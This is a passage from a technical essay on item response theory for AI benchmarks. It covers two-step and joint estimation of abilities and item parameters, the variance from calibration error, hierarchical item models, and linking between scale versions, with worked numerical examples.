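The two-step estimate of β is consistent if joint maximum likelihood is consistent for the same model, ξ and β can vary independently of each other, and step 1 estimates ξ consistently.

The first condition is hard for AI benchmarks to meet. It requires a single ability, local independence, and items that work the same way for the new models as for the pool. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into recent training data, the old difficulties no longer apply to recent models, and the corrected variance does not correct for this. The third condition rules out calibration by joint maximum likelihood on a short test because of the bias described earlier.

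Kuha and Bakk tested two violations of the model's assumptions. Step 1 assumes that ability is normally distributed, which can't be exactly true if ability depends on a covariate that isn't normal. They therefore simulated a covariate so skewed that an analyst would be expected to notice and transform it. With 200 respondents, the two-step estimates were biased, but the joint estimates were more biased, so the bias did not come from the normal assumption in step 1. This is fairly reassuring for calibration pools, in which weak and strong models may form separate clusters.

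The second violation did more harm. Two of the items that measured one ability also depended on another ability in the model, but the fitted model left out that dependence. Both methods then gave clearly biased slopes. The bias was somewhat smaller for the two-step method, but Kuha and Bakk don't present the method as protection against a wrong measurement model.

Another assumption is that respondents are independent, but AI models often share a base model, training data or a developer. Di Mari and Kuha (2025), in *Estimating the variance-covariance matrix of two-step estimates of latent variable models*, note that the two-step principle extends to clustered data, such as pupils within classes, if the structural model represents the clusters. An analyst could treat model families as clusters.

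### The two parts of the variance

Kuha and Bakk write the variance of the two-step estimate as a sum. Let n be the number of models in the calibration pool, as before, and let m be the number of models in step 2. Then

Var(β̃) = (V₂ + V₁) / m

V₂ = A⁻¹

V₁ = (m/n) · A⁻¹ C′ Σ C A⁻¹

A is the Fisher information about β that one model in step 2 provides, so V₂ is the variance that would remain if the item parameters were known exactly. Ordinary software reports V₂ after step 2. Σ/n is the variance matrix of the item estimates from step 1. C is the cross-information matrix between ξ and β, and A⁻¹C′ measures how far the estimate of β moves when the item parameters change slightly. V₁ combines the uncertainty in the item parameters with the sensitivity of the β estimate to them. If that estimate hardly depends on an item, even a large error in the item's difficulty adds little to V₁.

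After division by m, the first part of the variance shrinks as evaluators test more new models. The factor m/n in the second part becomes 1/n, leaving A⁻¹C′ΣCA⁻¹/n. This term does not depend on m, so testing more new models against the same calibration does not reduce it.

Suppose the two parts are equal when the pool and the set of new models are the same size. The next table covers other sizes. Its last column gives the coverage, calculated from the normal distribution, of a nominal 95% interval that leaves out V₁.

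| Calibration pool compared with new models | V₁ relative to V₂ | V₂'s share of the variance | Coverage without V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many | 0.03 | 97% | 95% |
| 4 times as many | 0.25 | 80% | 92% |
| Same number | 1 | 50% | 83% |
| Half as many | 2 | 33% | 74% |
| A quarter as many | 4 | 20% | 62% |

The top row resembles the 36-country analysis, which used nearly 59,000 respondents in step 1 and between 1,000 and 2,000 per country in step 2. Kuha and Bakk concluded that they could safely ignore V₁. AI evaluators rarely have so much more data in step 1 than in step 2. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 models and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on up to 192, so a study of 50 or 100 new models would belong in the middle of the table.

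The variance formula requires C, which neither step produces. Kuha and Bakk obtained it by starting a joint estimation at the two-step estimates and stopping after one iteration. Di Mari and Kuha avoid computing C by drawing many sets of item parameters from the sampling distribution that step 1 implies and repeating step 2 with each set. The variance of the resulting β estimates replaces V₁/m, and the analyst adds it to the variance that step 2 reports. In large samples this gives the same result as the formula, and in their simulations the two methods performed about equally well.

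Levy (2023) proposed a Bayesian version of the idea that draws item parameters from their posterior distribution. An evaluator who calibrates by MCMC, as Hofmann and colleagues did, already has such draws. Keeping them, instead of only one value of a and b per item, would supply most of what the correction needs.

### How much V₁ matters in simulations

Kuha and Bakk's main simulation concerns the slope in a regression of one ability on another, with each ability measured by its own set of items. They varied the number of respondents (200 or 1,000), the number of items per ability (4 or 8), the items' discrimination (about 1.5 or 2.2), the share of positive answers (50% or about 80%) and the true slope (0, 0.447 or 0.632). They generated 1,000 datasets for each of the 48 combinations.

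The corrected 95% intervals contained the true slope in 93% to 98% of datasets with 1,000 respondents and in 89% to 100% with 200. With 200, the intervals were too wide in some settings with a true slope of 0 and too narrow in some of the others. In the worst case, with four weak items, lopsided answers and a slope of 0.632, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.607 while the average standard error was 0.439. The correction relies on large-sample theory, and 200 respondents are not always enough when the items are weak.

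Leaving out V₁ did far more damage, but only when there was a relationship to estimate:

| True slope | V₂'s share of the variance | Coverage with V₂ alone | Coverage with V₂ and V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78–99% | 94–96% | 95–100% |
| 0.447 | 39–44% | 75–83% | 89–96% |
| 0.632 | 24–31% | 65–74% | 90–96% |

The ranges cover both sample sizes. Increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 respondents did not improve the uncorrected intervals, because the same respondents took part in both steps, so both parts of the variance shrank together.

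The slope matters because much of the calibration error acts like an error in the unit of measurement. If all discriminations come out 10% too high, abilities come out about 10% too close together, and any difference or slope calculated from them is about 10% too small. This error grows with the slope and is zero when the slope is zero, so a test for whether there is any trend can still be valid without V₁, while an estimate of how steep the trend is may not be.

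Part of the effect in these simulations probably comes from letting a single item define the unit, because any error in that item's discrimination stretches the whole scale. Another of Kuha and Bakk's simulations, in which an observed covariate predicts ability, gives an idea of the size. With 1,000 respondents, eight strong items and the steepest slope, V₁ alone amounts to a standard error of about 7.5% of the slope. If the pool's standard deviation had defined the unit, as is usual for AI benchmarks, its sampling error would have been roughly 1/√(2n), which is 2% with 1,000 respondents but 7% with 100. AI evaluators' small pools therefore cancel much of the benefit of this convention.

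### Why not regress on the estimated scores?

The obvious shortcut is to score every model and then run an ordinary regression on the scores. Kuha and Bakk included this naive three-step method in their simulations, with posterior means as scores. For a true slope of 0.632, 200 respondents, and items with a discrimination of about 1.5 that half the respondents answer positively, the average errors were:

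| Items per ability | Regression on scores | Two-step | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.223 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| 8 | −0.142 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

With four items, the regression on scores gave an average slope of 0.41, about 65% of the true value. With eight items, the average slope was 78% of the true value.

This happens because the prior pulls scores towards the pool's average, and the pull is strong with so few items. If the reliability of the scores is 0.65, test takers with true abilities of 2 and −2 receive scores of about 1.3 and −1.3. Because the scores are 35% too close together, the estimated slope is 35% too flat. Adding respondents lowers coverage, since the interval narrows around the wrong value. In the simulation with an observed covariate, eight strong items and the steepest slope, coverage for the regression on scores fell from 43% with 200 respondents to 6% with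 1,000.

Bias also depends on whether the scores are the predictor or the outcome in the regression. Kuha and Bakk found essentially no bias when the posterior mean was the predictor and the outcome was observed directly. That would cover a study that uses ability scores to predict, say, how often a model completes a customer's task, but not a study of how ability depends on release date. Maximum likelihood scores, by contrast, don't shrink towards the average, so they cause few problems as the outcome, but their random errors flatten the slope when they are the predictor.

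Adjusted versions of the three-step method exist for other kinds of models. For IRT, Kuha and Bakk argue that they are either unavailable or pointless. If every item has its own estimated parameters, almost every pattern of answers gives a different score, so the scores hold the same information as the answers. A correct adjustment would then reproduce the two-step estimate with more work.

On a full AI benchmark, though, the bias should nearly vanish. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard one, predicts how reliability grows with the number of items. Starting from the 65% recovered with four items, it predicts 79% with eight, close to the 78% in the simulation, and about 92% with 25, 96% with 50 and 99.8% with 1,000. So an analyst with complete answers to thousands of questions can regress on scores with little loss from this bias.

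If a short adaptive test stops at a standard error of 0.3 and the pool's standard deviation is 1, posterior means flatten a trend by roughly 9%. At the threshold of 0.1 that Li and colleagues used for ATLAS, they flatten it by about 1%. Two-step estimation avoids this flattening in both cases and can use adaptive data directly. The likelihood leaves out the items that a model didn't receive, which is valid because the choice of items depended only on answers already in the data.

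Adding items does not make V₁ disappear in the same way. When the true slope was above zero, going from four items to eight slightly lowered V₂'s share of the variance in the main simulation. In the simulation with a normally distributed observed covariate, the same increase raised that share by at most five percentage points. Longer tests measure each new model better, but the unit of the scale still depends on the same pool.

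### A trend in ability among new models

No published work seems to apply the two-step estimator, with its corrected variance, to AI benchmarks. The nearest is *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses IRT to estimate scaling laws, the relationships between a model's performance and resources such as training compute. Estimating these relationships is a structural problem, and the paper's data have the right form for the two-step estimator because they come from a calibration phase and an adaptive testing phase.

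Suppose an evaluator has calibrated a benchmark on n = 100 older models, with the usual scale on which the pool has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator has since tested m = 60 newer models and wants to know how fast ability is rising. The structural model is

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the release date of model i in years and εᵢ is a normal error with standard deviation σ. The analysis then goes as follows:

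1. Calibrate the items on the 100 older models. Keep ξ̃ and its estimated variance matrix.
2. With ξ̃ fixed, find the β₀, β₁ and σ that make the answers of the 60 new models most probable.
3. Draw 200 sets of item parameters from a normal distribution centered on ξ̃ with that variance matrix, and repeat step 2 for each set.
4. Add the variance of the 200 slopes to the squared standard error from step 2.

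Suppose the slope is 0.80 pool standard deviations per year, step 2 gives a standard error of 0.10, and the 200 slopes have a standard deviation of 0.06. The corrected standard error is √(0.10² + 0.06²), or about 0.117, and the 95% interval widens modestly, from 0.60–1.00 to 0.57–1.03.

If the evaluator tests 240 new models instead of 60, the standard error from step 2 falls to 0.05. The 0.06 from the calibration does not change, so the corrected standard error is 0.078. An interval based on step 2 alone would cover the true value only 79% of the time. In this example, the correction matters more in the larger study, even though that study looks more precise.

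The draws in item 3 also show which calibration errors affect a trend. A draw in which all difficulties are 0.3 higher raises β₀ by 0.3 and leaves the slope, β₁, unchanged. A draw with higher discriminations flattens the slope, as does one in which only the hard items are easier, because those items provide most of the information about the newest and strongest models.

Replacing the date with the logarithm of training compute means repeating only the later steps, because the calibration doesn't involve x. But many developers do not disclose compute. Kuha and Bakk drop units with a missing covariate from step 2, but still use their answers in step 1 where possible. This gives valid estimates only if whether the covariate is missing does not depend on ability. If the developers of the strongest models are the least likely to disclose compute, that condition fails, and the slope among models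 with known compute may not hold for the rest. Where outsiders have estimated the compute, the method treats their estimates as exact.

A large benchmark can also make the variance correction unreliable. The 12,257 questions of MMLU-Pro have 24,514 item parameters under the 2PL, and 48 models are too few to estimate the variance matrix of those parameters reliably without strong priors. An analyst could restrict the trend study to a few hundred items or use the Rasch model.

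V measures the uncertainty of β, which is estimated from all the new models together. It does not give a corrected interval for any one of the 60 abilities, because the variance of a single model's score must be calculated separately. Reporting V would therefore not help a leaderboard that publishes one ability per model. The estimator is designed for studies that compare groups, such as open-weight and closed models, or models from one year and the next.

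### When the calibrated items define the scale

Kuha and Bakk give a reason for sometimes leaving out V₁. Once step 1 is complete, an analyst can treat the calibrated items as the definition of the ability. There is then no separate true ξ from which ξ̃ could differ, and β describes the relationship between x and ability as those items define it. They consider this definition desirable or harmless in many applications, but warn that in others, leaving out V₁ may lead to "serious underestimation" of the variance.

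The argument has some force for AI benchmarks. An organization that publishes a list of item parameters and scores every later model against it has, in effect, set a fixed scale. Users who want to know how fast scores on that scale are rising needn't care what scale a different pool of models would have produced. The pool may also count as fixed. If the unit is defined as the standard deviation of these 100 models, rather than of a wider population they represent, the 7% sampling error in the unit disappears.

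An organization can choose the zero point and unit of an IRT scale as it likes, but the relative difficulties of the items are claims about how models behave, and data can contradict them. Suppose the calibration overestimates one item's difficulty by 0.3 relative to another's. If every model answers both items, the error affects all of them similarly and can reasonably be treated as part of the scale's definition. But if an adaptive test gives the first item to some models and the second to others, two equally able models will tend to get different ability estimates, even if the organization declares its published parameters correct by definition.

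The defense is therefore strongest when every new model answers every item on a fixed list and the conclusions are about that list. It is weaker for adaptive tests, and weaker still when someone compares a trend with one from another calibration or presents it as the pace of progress in mathematics or coding generally. For those uses, the calibration pool is one of many that could have set the scale, so the standard error should include V₁.

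## The case for estimating items and models together

The two-step correction widens the interval for a trend but leaves the item parameters unchanged. If an evaluator calibrated a benchmark on 100 models and has since tested 240 more, the item difficulties still depend only on the first 100. Joint estimation uses the answers of all 340 models to estimate both the item parameters and the abilities.

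In the earlier trend example with 240 new models, calibration error contributed 0.06 to a standard error of 0.078. If that contribution shrank with the square root of the number of models, joint estimation would reduce it to about 0.033 and the standard error to about 0.060. This is a best case, because the new answers improve the estimates of relative difficulty but don't show how well the 100 pool models represent the population whose standard deviation defines the unit.

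The gain comes more from the extra answers than from the joint fit. Kuha and Bakk show that the variances of one-step and two-step estimates differ only in the uncertainty about the item parameters, and they expect the difference to be small when both methods use the same data. An evaluator who recalibrated on all 340 models and then ran step two would probably get most of the gain.

### Items as random effects

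A hierarchical model treats items the way marginal maximum likelihood treats abilities, as draws from a distribution. With the Rasch curve and a release date xᵢ for each model, it could be

θᵢ ~ N(β₀ + β₁xᵢ, σ²)  and  bⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The program estimates the trend, the spread of abilities, the spread of difficulties, and every θ and b from the whole table of answers. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review, describes the basic IRT models as special cases of generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models with random effects. In the basic IRT models, each test taker's ability is a random effect, and the hierarchical version adds a random effect for each item.

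This pulls poorly measured items towards the average. Suppose difficulties have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the benchmark, and the answers to one item alone give a difficulty estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. The combined estimate is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. An item that every model passes has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of difficulty, but it also gets a usable estimate this way.

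A Bayesian fit produces one posterior distribution for all the unknowns. For a single model's ability, the posterior variance has two parts:

Var(θ | data) = E[Var(θ | ξ, data)] + Var(E[θ | ξ, data])

The first part is the average uncertainty that would remain if the item parameters were known, and it roughly equals the square of the conditional standard error. The second part, which fixed-parameter scoring leaves out, measures how far the ability estimate moves as the item parameters vary over the values the data allow.

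The analyst can use the same posterior to get an interval for the difference in ability between two models, by subtracting one ability from the other in every MCMC draw. Errors that affect both models equally cancel, so the interval reflects only errors that affect them differently.

### When there are too many free parameters

Some joint methods have no such distributions. Joint maximum likelihood, for example, treats every ability as a free parameter, which causes the bias in item estimates mentioned earlier. Neyman and Scott described this incidental-parameter problem for a linear model in 1948, and *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) cites later work showing that it also affects joint estimation in IRT.

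In a Rasch test with two items whose difficulties differ by 1, joint maximum likelihood estimates the difference as 2, and testing more models doesn't correct the error. Models that pass both items or fail both provide no information about the difference. Among those that pass exactly one, 73% pass the easier one, whatever their ability. Joint maximum likelihood assigns all of these models an ability midway between the two difficulties. At that ability, only 62% would be expected to pass the easier item if the difference were 1, so the method has to estimate a difference of 2 to match the 73%.

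With J items, the scale stretches by a factor of roughly J/(J − 1), or 1% for 100 items. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (Chen and Li, 2017) establishes a form of consistency for a constrained version of the method when items and test takers both grow in number, even if many answers are missing. According to *Item Response Theory*, the typical error in the item parameters then shrinks with the square root of the smaller of the two numbers.

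AI benchmarks usually have fewer models than items, which reverses the usual problem. The Rasch formula treats ability and difficulty symmetrically. If two models answer an unlimited number of items and every difficulty is a free parameter, the estimated gap between the models is twice the true gap. With 20 models the overestimate is about 5%, and with 100 it is 1%. The bias is probably worse in the 2PL, because each new item adds two parameters. If the pool's standard deviation fixes the unit, the bias appears as discriminations that are too high, which makes conditional standard errors too small. Giving the items a distribution can correct this, but averaging over abilities, as marginal maximum likelihood does, can't, because it is the number of item parameters that keeps growing.

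### Adding models that report probabilities

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, measure how much new respondents improve a joint fit. On multiple-choice tests, some evaluation systems record the probability a model assigns to the correct option, while others record only whether the answer was right. The paper's fractional-response method fits one 2PL model to both kinds of response. It counts a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a right answer and assumes that both kinds have the same expected value.

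The researchers simulated 100 items and 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, then added more models. Adding 50 models that reported probabilities reduced the uncertainty in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The ability estimates of the original 100 models improved only modestly, because those models had answered no further questions. Better item parameters therefore make an existing score only slightly more precise when most of its uncertainty comes from the model's own answers.

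Adding data can also make item estimates less precise. This happened at first when Takayama and Shimizu began with 100 models that reported probabilities and added some with right-or-wrong answers. The method weights noisy and precise responses equally, whereas a full likelihood with a correct model of the noise would weight them differently.

They also applied the method to MMLU, fitting each of its 57 subjects separately. The data covered 6,465 models with probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, and 22 with both. For those 22, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.175 when the calculation treated the item parameters as fixed and 0.239 when it accounted for their estimation. Joint estimation put both types of response on one scale, but the ability estimates still depended on the type, and HELM answers tended to give higher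 ones. A model that assigns 60% to the correct option and less to each of the others, for instance, scores 0.6 when the response is a probability and 1 when it is a right-or-wrong answer.

### Averaging over task difficulty

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models from METR, a research non-profit. METR defines a model's time horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. The analysis treats items as random but leaves the abilities free.

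METR's approach assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead give each task a difficulty with three parts:

difficulty = f(log human time) + task-family effect + individual deviation

The function f is a smooth curve that can only rise, and the other two parts are random effects. These allow tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty for AI, and tasks from the same family to be similar in difficulty. To find the chance that a model completes a new one-hour task, the analyst averages the model's success probability over the difficulties such a task might have.

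This average differs from the probability at the average difficulty. If a model's ability is 2 above the average difficulty and discrimination is 1, the model succeeds on a task of average difficulty 88% of the time. If difficulties vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2, its expected success rate across tasks is about 77%.

The estimated f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In cross-validation on held-out task families, the new estimates beat a variant of METR's method on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

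The improvement over the baseline is only partly due to the hierarchical model, since a simpler model with the same kind of curve but no random difficulties also beat the baseline on every measure. Nguyen and Fithian also tried a stepwise version, which fits a Rasch model first and then regresses the estimated difficulties on human time, and found it nearly competitive with both. They contribute a set of point estimates, so the comparison doesn't show which method would give better intervals.

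### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also sees advantages in random item effects. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its publication NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider because it must allow for the choice of questions.

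NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, with question difficulty as a random effect, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the mixed model was well specified, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages and its intervals were narrower. The method requires additional assumptions but lets evaluators check some of them.

NIST mainly recommends that evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It calls mixed models one promising approach and says no single formula suits every evaluation.

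### What a joint fit costs

Each refit can change scores that evaluators have already published, even if the scale stays fixed, because new answers change the item parameter estimates. A hierarchical model that uses release date can also give different scores to AI systems with identical answers. Suppose it predicts an average ability of 0 for systems from 2024 and 1.6 for systems from 2026, with a residual standard deviation of 0.6. On a test with a conditional standard error of 0.3, the prediction gets a fifth of the weight, so the newer system scores 0.32 higher for the same answers. With a standard error of 0.1, the difference is only about 0.04. Using release date this way makes sense for estimating a trend but is hard to defend on a leaderboard.

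Computation can be another obstacle. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 2PL to 2,211 models on six benchmarks with 541 to 12,032 items. The standard program mirt, which uses the EM algorithm, failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks. The paper's own algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. However, it treats all abilities and item parameters as free and returns a single value for each, so it doesn't supply a posterior.

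The remaining drawback of joint estimation is interpretational confounding, the shift in the meaning of ability that Kuha and Bakk observed when they added covariates to their job survey. Suppose some questions have leaked into recent training data. Newer models pass them more often, so success on these questions correlates strongly with release date. In a joint model that includes release date, this correlation can raise the leaked questions' estimated discrimination and give them more weight. The ability estimate then partly reflects whatever newer models do better, and the estimated trend becomes steeper. Two-step estimation avoids this effect because it leaves release date out of the calibration, but leaked questions can still distort the calibration if the pool includes recent models.

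The time-horizon model has a mild form of the same circularity. Human time helps to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian then plot those difficulties against human time to judge how well human time predicts difficulty. Human time has little influence on the estimates for tasks with informative results from many AI models. It is also reassuring that their stepwise version, which doesn't use human time in the first step, performs about equally well.

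### Recalibrating periodically

An evaluator can avoid constant changes by fixing the item parameters between scheduled recalibrations. New models get scores on the current scale. Once a year, say, the evaluator refits the items to all the answers collected and publishes a new version of the scale.

If the old answers are still available, the evaluator can keep the original pool's mean at 0 and standard deviation at 1 in the new fit. The zero point and unit then keep their meaning, and models that answered overlapping sets of items automatically share the scale. Individual scores will still move a little as the item estimates improve.

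If the calibrations are separate, the evaluator needs a linking function. When the calibrations share items, one simple method is to match the mean and standard deviation of those items' difficulties. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are 0.2 and 1.0 on the old scale and −0.9 and 0.8 on the new one. The multiplier is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 and the shift is 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.325, so an ability of 1.0 on the new scale corresponds to 2.575 on the old. The multiplier and shift are estimates, so the standard error of any comparison across versions should include their error.

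That error can be large when the link depends on a few models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A doubling on the old version thus corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 2.6. The regression also does not account for measurement error in the old horizons.

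Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. With the same noise and spread of scores, detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. Costa therefore recommends that benchmark designers choose in advance a panel of common systems or items that covers the earlier range of scores and several model families.

### Is accuracy enough?

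An evaluator who reports plain accuracy instead of estimating abilities still relies on a theory of capability. IRT assumes that an unobserved trait produces the answers and that some items reveal more about it than others. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), a paper on the theories behind AI evaluations, compares this theory with several alternatives. One represents capability as a set of separate skills, each mastered or not. Another, classical test theory, treats a score as a true value plus random error, which in practice means averaging over the questions, as plain accuracy does.

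The choice matters when two models have equal accuracy because, as Jo and Wilson point out, the models' IRT abilities can still differ if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. For example, a test might have four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. If one model passes only the first pair and another passes only the second, both score 50%, but their maximum likelihood abilities are about 0.86 and −0.86. Someone who cares about performance on these four tasks should call the models equal, but someone who believes that the tasks measure a single trait and trusts the estimated discriminations should not.

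Jo and Wilson make this point in theory, but their experiment with seven open-source models and eight language tasks illustrates a slightly different one. A Qwen model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower IRT ability on the one with easier questions. Rankings by accuracy and by ability generally agreed, although IRT, using fewer questions, separated some models that accuracy could not. The two WinoGrande models from the ATLAS study are a real example of equal accuracy with different abilities.

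The critique also limits the claim that one posterior captures all the uncertainty, because a posterior covers only the sources of variation included in the statistical model. Jo and Wilson stress that AI models' answers shift systematically with wording, settings and context. A joint fit to answers from a single prompt format can give a narrow interval that doesn't reflect how much the scores would change under another format.

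When every model answers the same few hundred questions, accuracy with a confidence interval is often enough. If a model gets 70% of 500 questions right, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 66% to 74%. NIST considers this interval valid for generalized accuracy, though wider than necessary. It requires no calibration pool, and adding models later doesn't change it. The questions do need to be a reasonable sample of the wider population, and an analyst comparing two models should use their paired answers.

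When models have answered different questions, accuracy is not enough, and the evaluator has to decide whether to fix the item difficulties or estimate them again. When accuracy and IRT can both be used, Jo and Wilson advise analyzing the data under more than one theory and explaining any disagreement between the results.

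## How much uncertainty does fixing the item parameters leave out?

The variance term V₁ from the two-step estimator describes calibration error in a trend or a group mean. For a leaderboard, we need the calibration error in a single model's ability estimate.

### From item errors to one model's score

Maximum likelihood scoring chooses the θ that makes ∑ aⱼ(yⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) equal zero. Suppose the calibration places item j slightly too high. The expected chance of passing it falls, so the sum rises above zero, by Iⱼ for each unit of error, where Iⱼ is the item's information. Raising θ lowers the sum by the total information I per unit. The estimate therefore has to rise by Iⱼ/I times the error. The same steps for discrimination, with the answers replaced by their averages, give the full first-order formula:

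error in θ ≈ ∑ⱼ (Iⱼ/I) · (error in bⱼ) − ∑ⱼ (Iⱼ/I) · ((θ − bⱼ)/aⱼ) · (error in aⱼ)

*Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2025) gives the same two terms, which come from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues.

The weights Iⱼ/I add up to 1, so the difficulty part is a weighted average of the items' difficulty errors. An error in an item's discrimination has a first-order effect on the estimate only if the item's difficulty differs from the model's ability. If the model's ability is above the item's difficulty and the calibration makes the item's curve too steep, a given success rate implies a smaller distance between the two, and the ability estimate comes out too low.

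A new model's answers are independent of the answers in the calibration pool, so the two sources of variance add:

Var(θ̂) ≈ 1/I + Var(the sum above)

The conditional standard error treats the item parameters as known, so it leaves out the uncertainty from estimating them. The size of that uncertainty in the score depends mostly on whether the items' errors are independent of each other. Independent errors largely average out over a long test, but an error shared by all items passes into the score in full.

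### An example with 30 calibration models

The numbers below are calculated for a hypothetical case in which an evaluator calibrates a Rasch model on n = 30 AI models, treated as independent draws from a population whose abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new model with ability near 0 answers J items with difficulties near 0. Each item contributes about 0.25 to the information I, so 1/I is about 4/J.

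Each difficulty estimate depends on 30 right or wrong answers. Averaged over the population, one answer to such an item carries about 0.207 units of Fisher information about its difficulty, so the variance of the estimate is 1/(30 × 0.207), or about 0.16. A single item's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.4. These errors are independent across items, so their average over J items has a variance of only 0.16/J.

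The item difficulties also share an error. Calibration sets the pool's average ability to 0, but the average of 30 models drawn from a population differs from the population average by about 1/√30, or 0.18. If the pool is 0.18 stronger than the population, every difficulty comes out 0.18 too low, and so does every new model's ability. This adds 1/30 to the variance of each ability estimate, however long the test is.

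| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the new model's answers, 4/J | 0.0400 | 0.0040 |
| Independent difficulty errors, 0.16/J | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |
| Shared error in the zero point, 1/30 | 0.0333 | 0.0333 |
| Conditional standard error | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Full standard error | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Coverage of a 95% interval from the conditional standard error | 85% | 48% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 items makes the reported standard error about three times smaller, but the full standard error falls only from 0.27 to 0.19 and can't go below 0.18 however many items are added.

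In the 2PL, the pool usually defines the unit of the scale too. The standard deviation of 30 draws is off by about 1/√(2n), or 13%. Such an error changes all discriminations by one percentage and all difficulties by nearly the opposite percentage, and in the formula the two effects combine into an error proportional to θ. A model at θ = 0 isn't affected, while a model at θ = 3 moves by about 0.39. Together, the errors in the zero point and the unit have a variance of roughly

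(1 + θ²/2)/n

which for n = 30 means a standard error of 0.18 at θ = 0 and 0.43 at θ = 3. Newly released models tend to be stronger than the older models in the pool, so they are often in the part of the scale where this error is largest.

The calibration pool provides the least information about the items that best measure a strong model. On average, only about 2 of the 30 models would pass an item of difficulty 3, and all 30 would fail roughly one such item in nine. If the item's discrimination is known, the variance of its difficulty estimate is about 0.56. If the calibration has to estimate both, large-sample theory gives a variance near 3.9, although 30 models are too few to trust that theory. Averaged over 100 such items, a variance of 3.9 adds about 0.04 to the variance of the new model's ability estimate, as much as the randomness in the model's own answers does. In practice, priors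 would constrain these estimates.

Random item errors can also bias a score, which the first-order formula doesn't show. Uncertainty about an item's difficulty flattens its average curve, so it takes a higher θ to explain the same high success rate. The second-order terms that Fink and colleagues report imply that, in the 30-model example, a model 2 units above all its items would score about 0.06 too high, and one 2 units below would score about 0.06 too low. They cite work by Doebler in which the bias at the extremes of an adaptive test could reach 0.3 standard deviations or more, even though the item errors averaged zero.

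The example assumes that the 30 models are independent draws, which they may not be. If they came from ten families of three, with abilities correlated at 0.7 within a family, the variance of the pool's mean would be 2.4 times as large, and the shared error would grow from 0.18 to 0.28. The same problem arises in the calibration data of Balkır and colleagues, which have 68 rows from 17 models. The estimated error in the zero point is 0.12 if the rows are treated as independent, but 0.24 if only the models are.

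The other assumption is that the scale refers to a wider population of models. An organization that defines the zero point as the mean of these 30 models can drop the shared term, which lowers the full standard errors to 0.204 and 0.065, only slightly above the conditional ones. Near the middle of the scale, therefore, almost all the omitted uncertainty is about how well the 30 models represent other models, rather than about the relative difficulty of the items.

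### Why tests for people can usually ignore this

In the Rasch example, the ratio of the shared error to the error from the new model's own answers is (1/n)/(4/J), or J/(4n). Omitting the shared error is harmless when there are many more test takers than items, as is normal in psychology, but AI benchmarks usually have many more items than test takers.

*How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It covers 889 datasets from a public collection of cognitive tests, clinical questionnaires, personality inventories and attitude scales. The median dataset had 909 respondents and 18 items. Lee regards calibration uncertainty as a second-order contribution to reliability at that sample size.

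Lee also checked this on 29 datasets by drawing new samples of respondents and computing the reliability coefficient's standard error in two ways, either recalibrating the items in every sample or keeping the calibration fixed. The median ratio of the recalibrated standard error to the fixed one was 1.06, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.95 to 1.20. The coefficient describes a whole dataset, so this comparison doesn't measure the error in one person's score, but the J/(4n) rule leads to a similar conclusion there.

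The table applies the rule to Lee's median dataset and to three of the AI response matrices that Truong and Koyejo list. The last column shows how much the full standard error would exceed the conditional one for a new model in the middle of the scale.

| Data | Test takers, n | Items, J | J/(4n) | Full ÷ conditional standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median human dataset | 909 | 18 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
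| SWE-bench Verified | 134 | 500 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 72 | 1,055 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48 | 12,257 | 64 | 8.1 |

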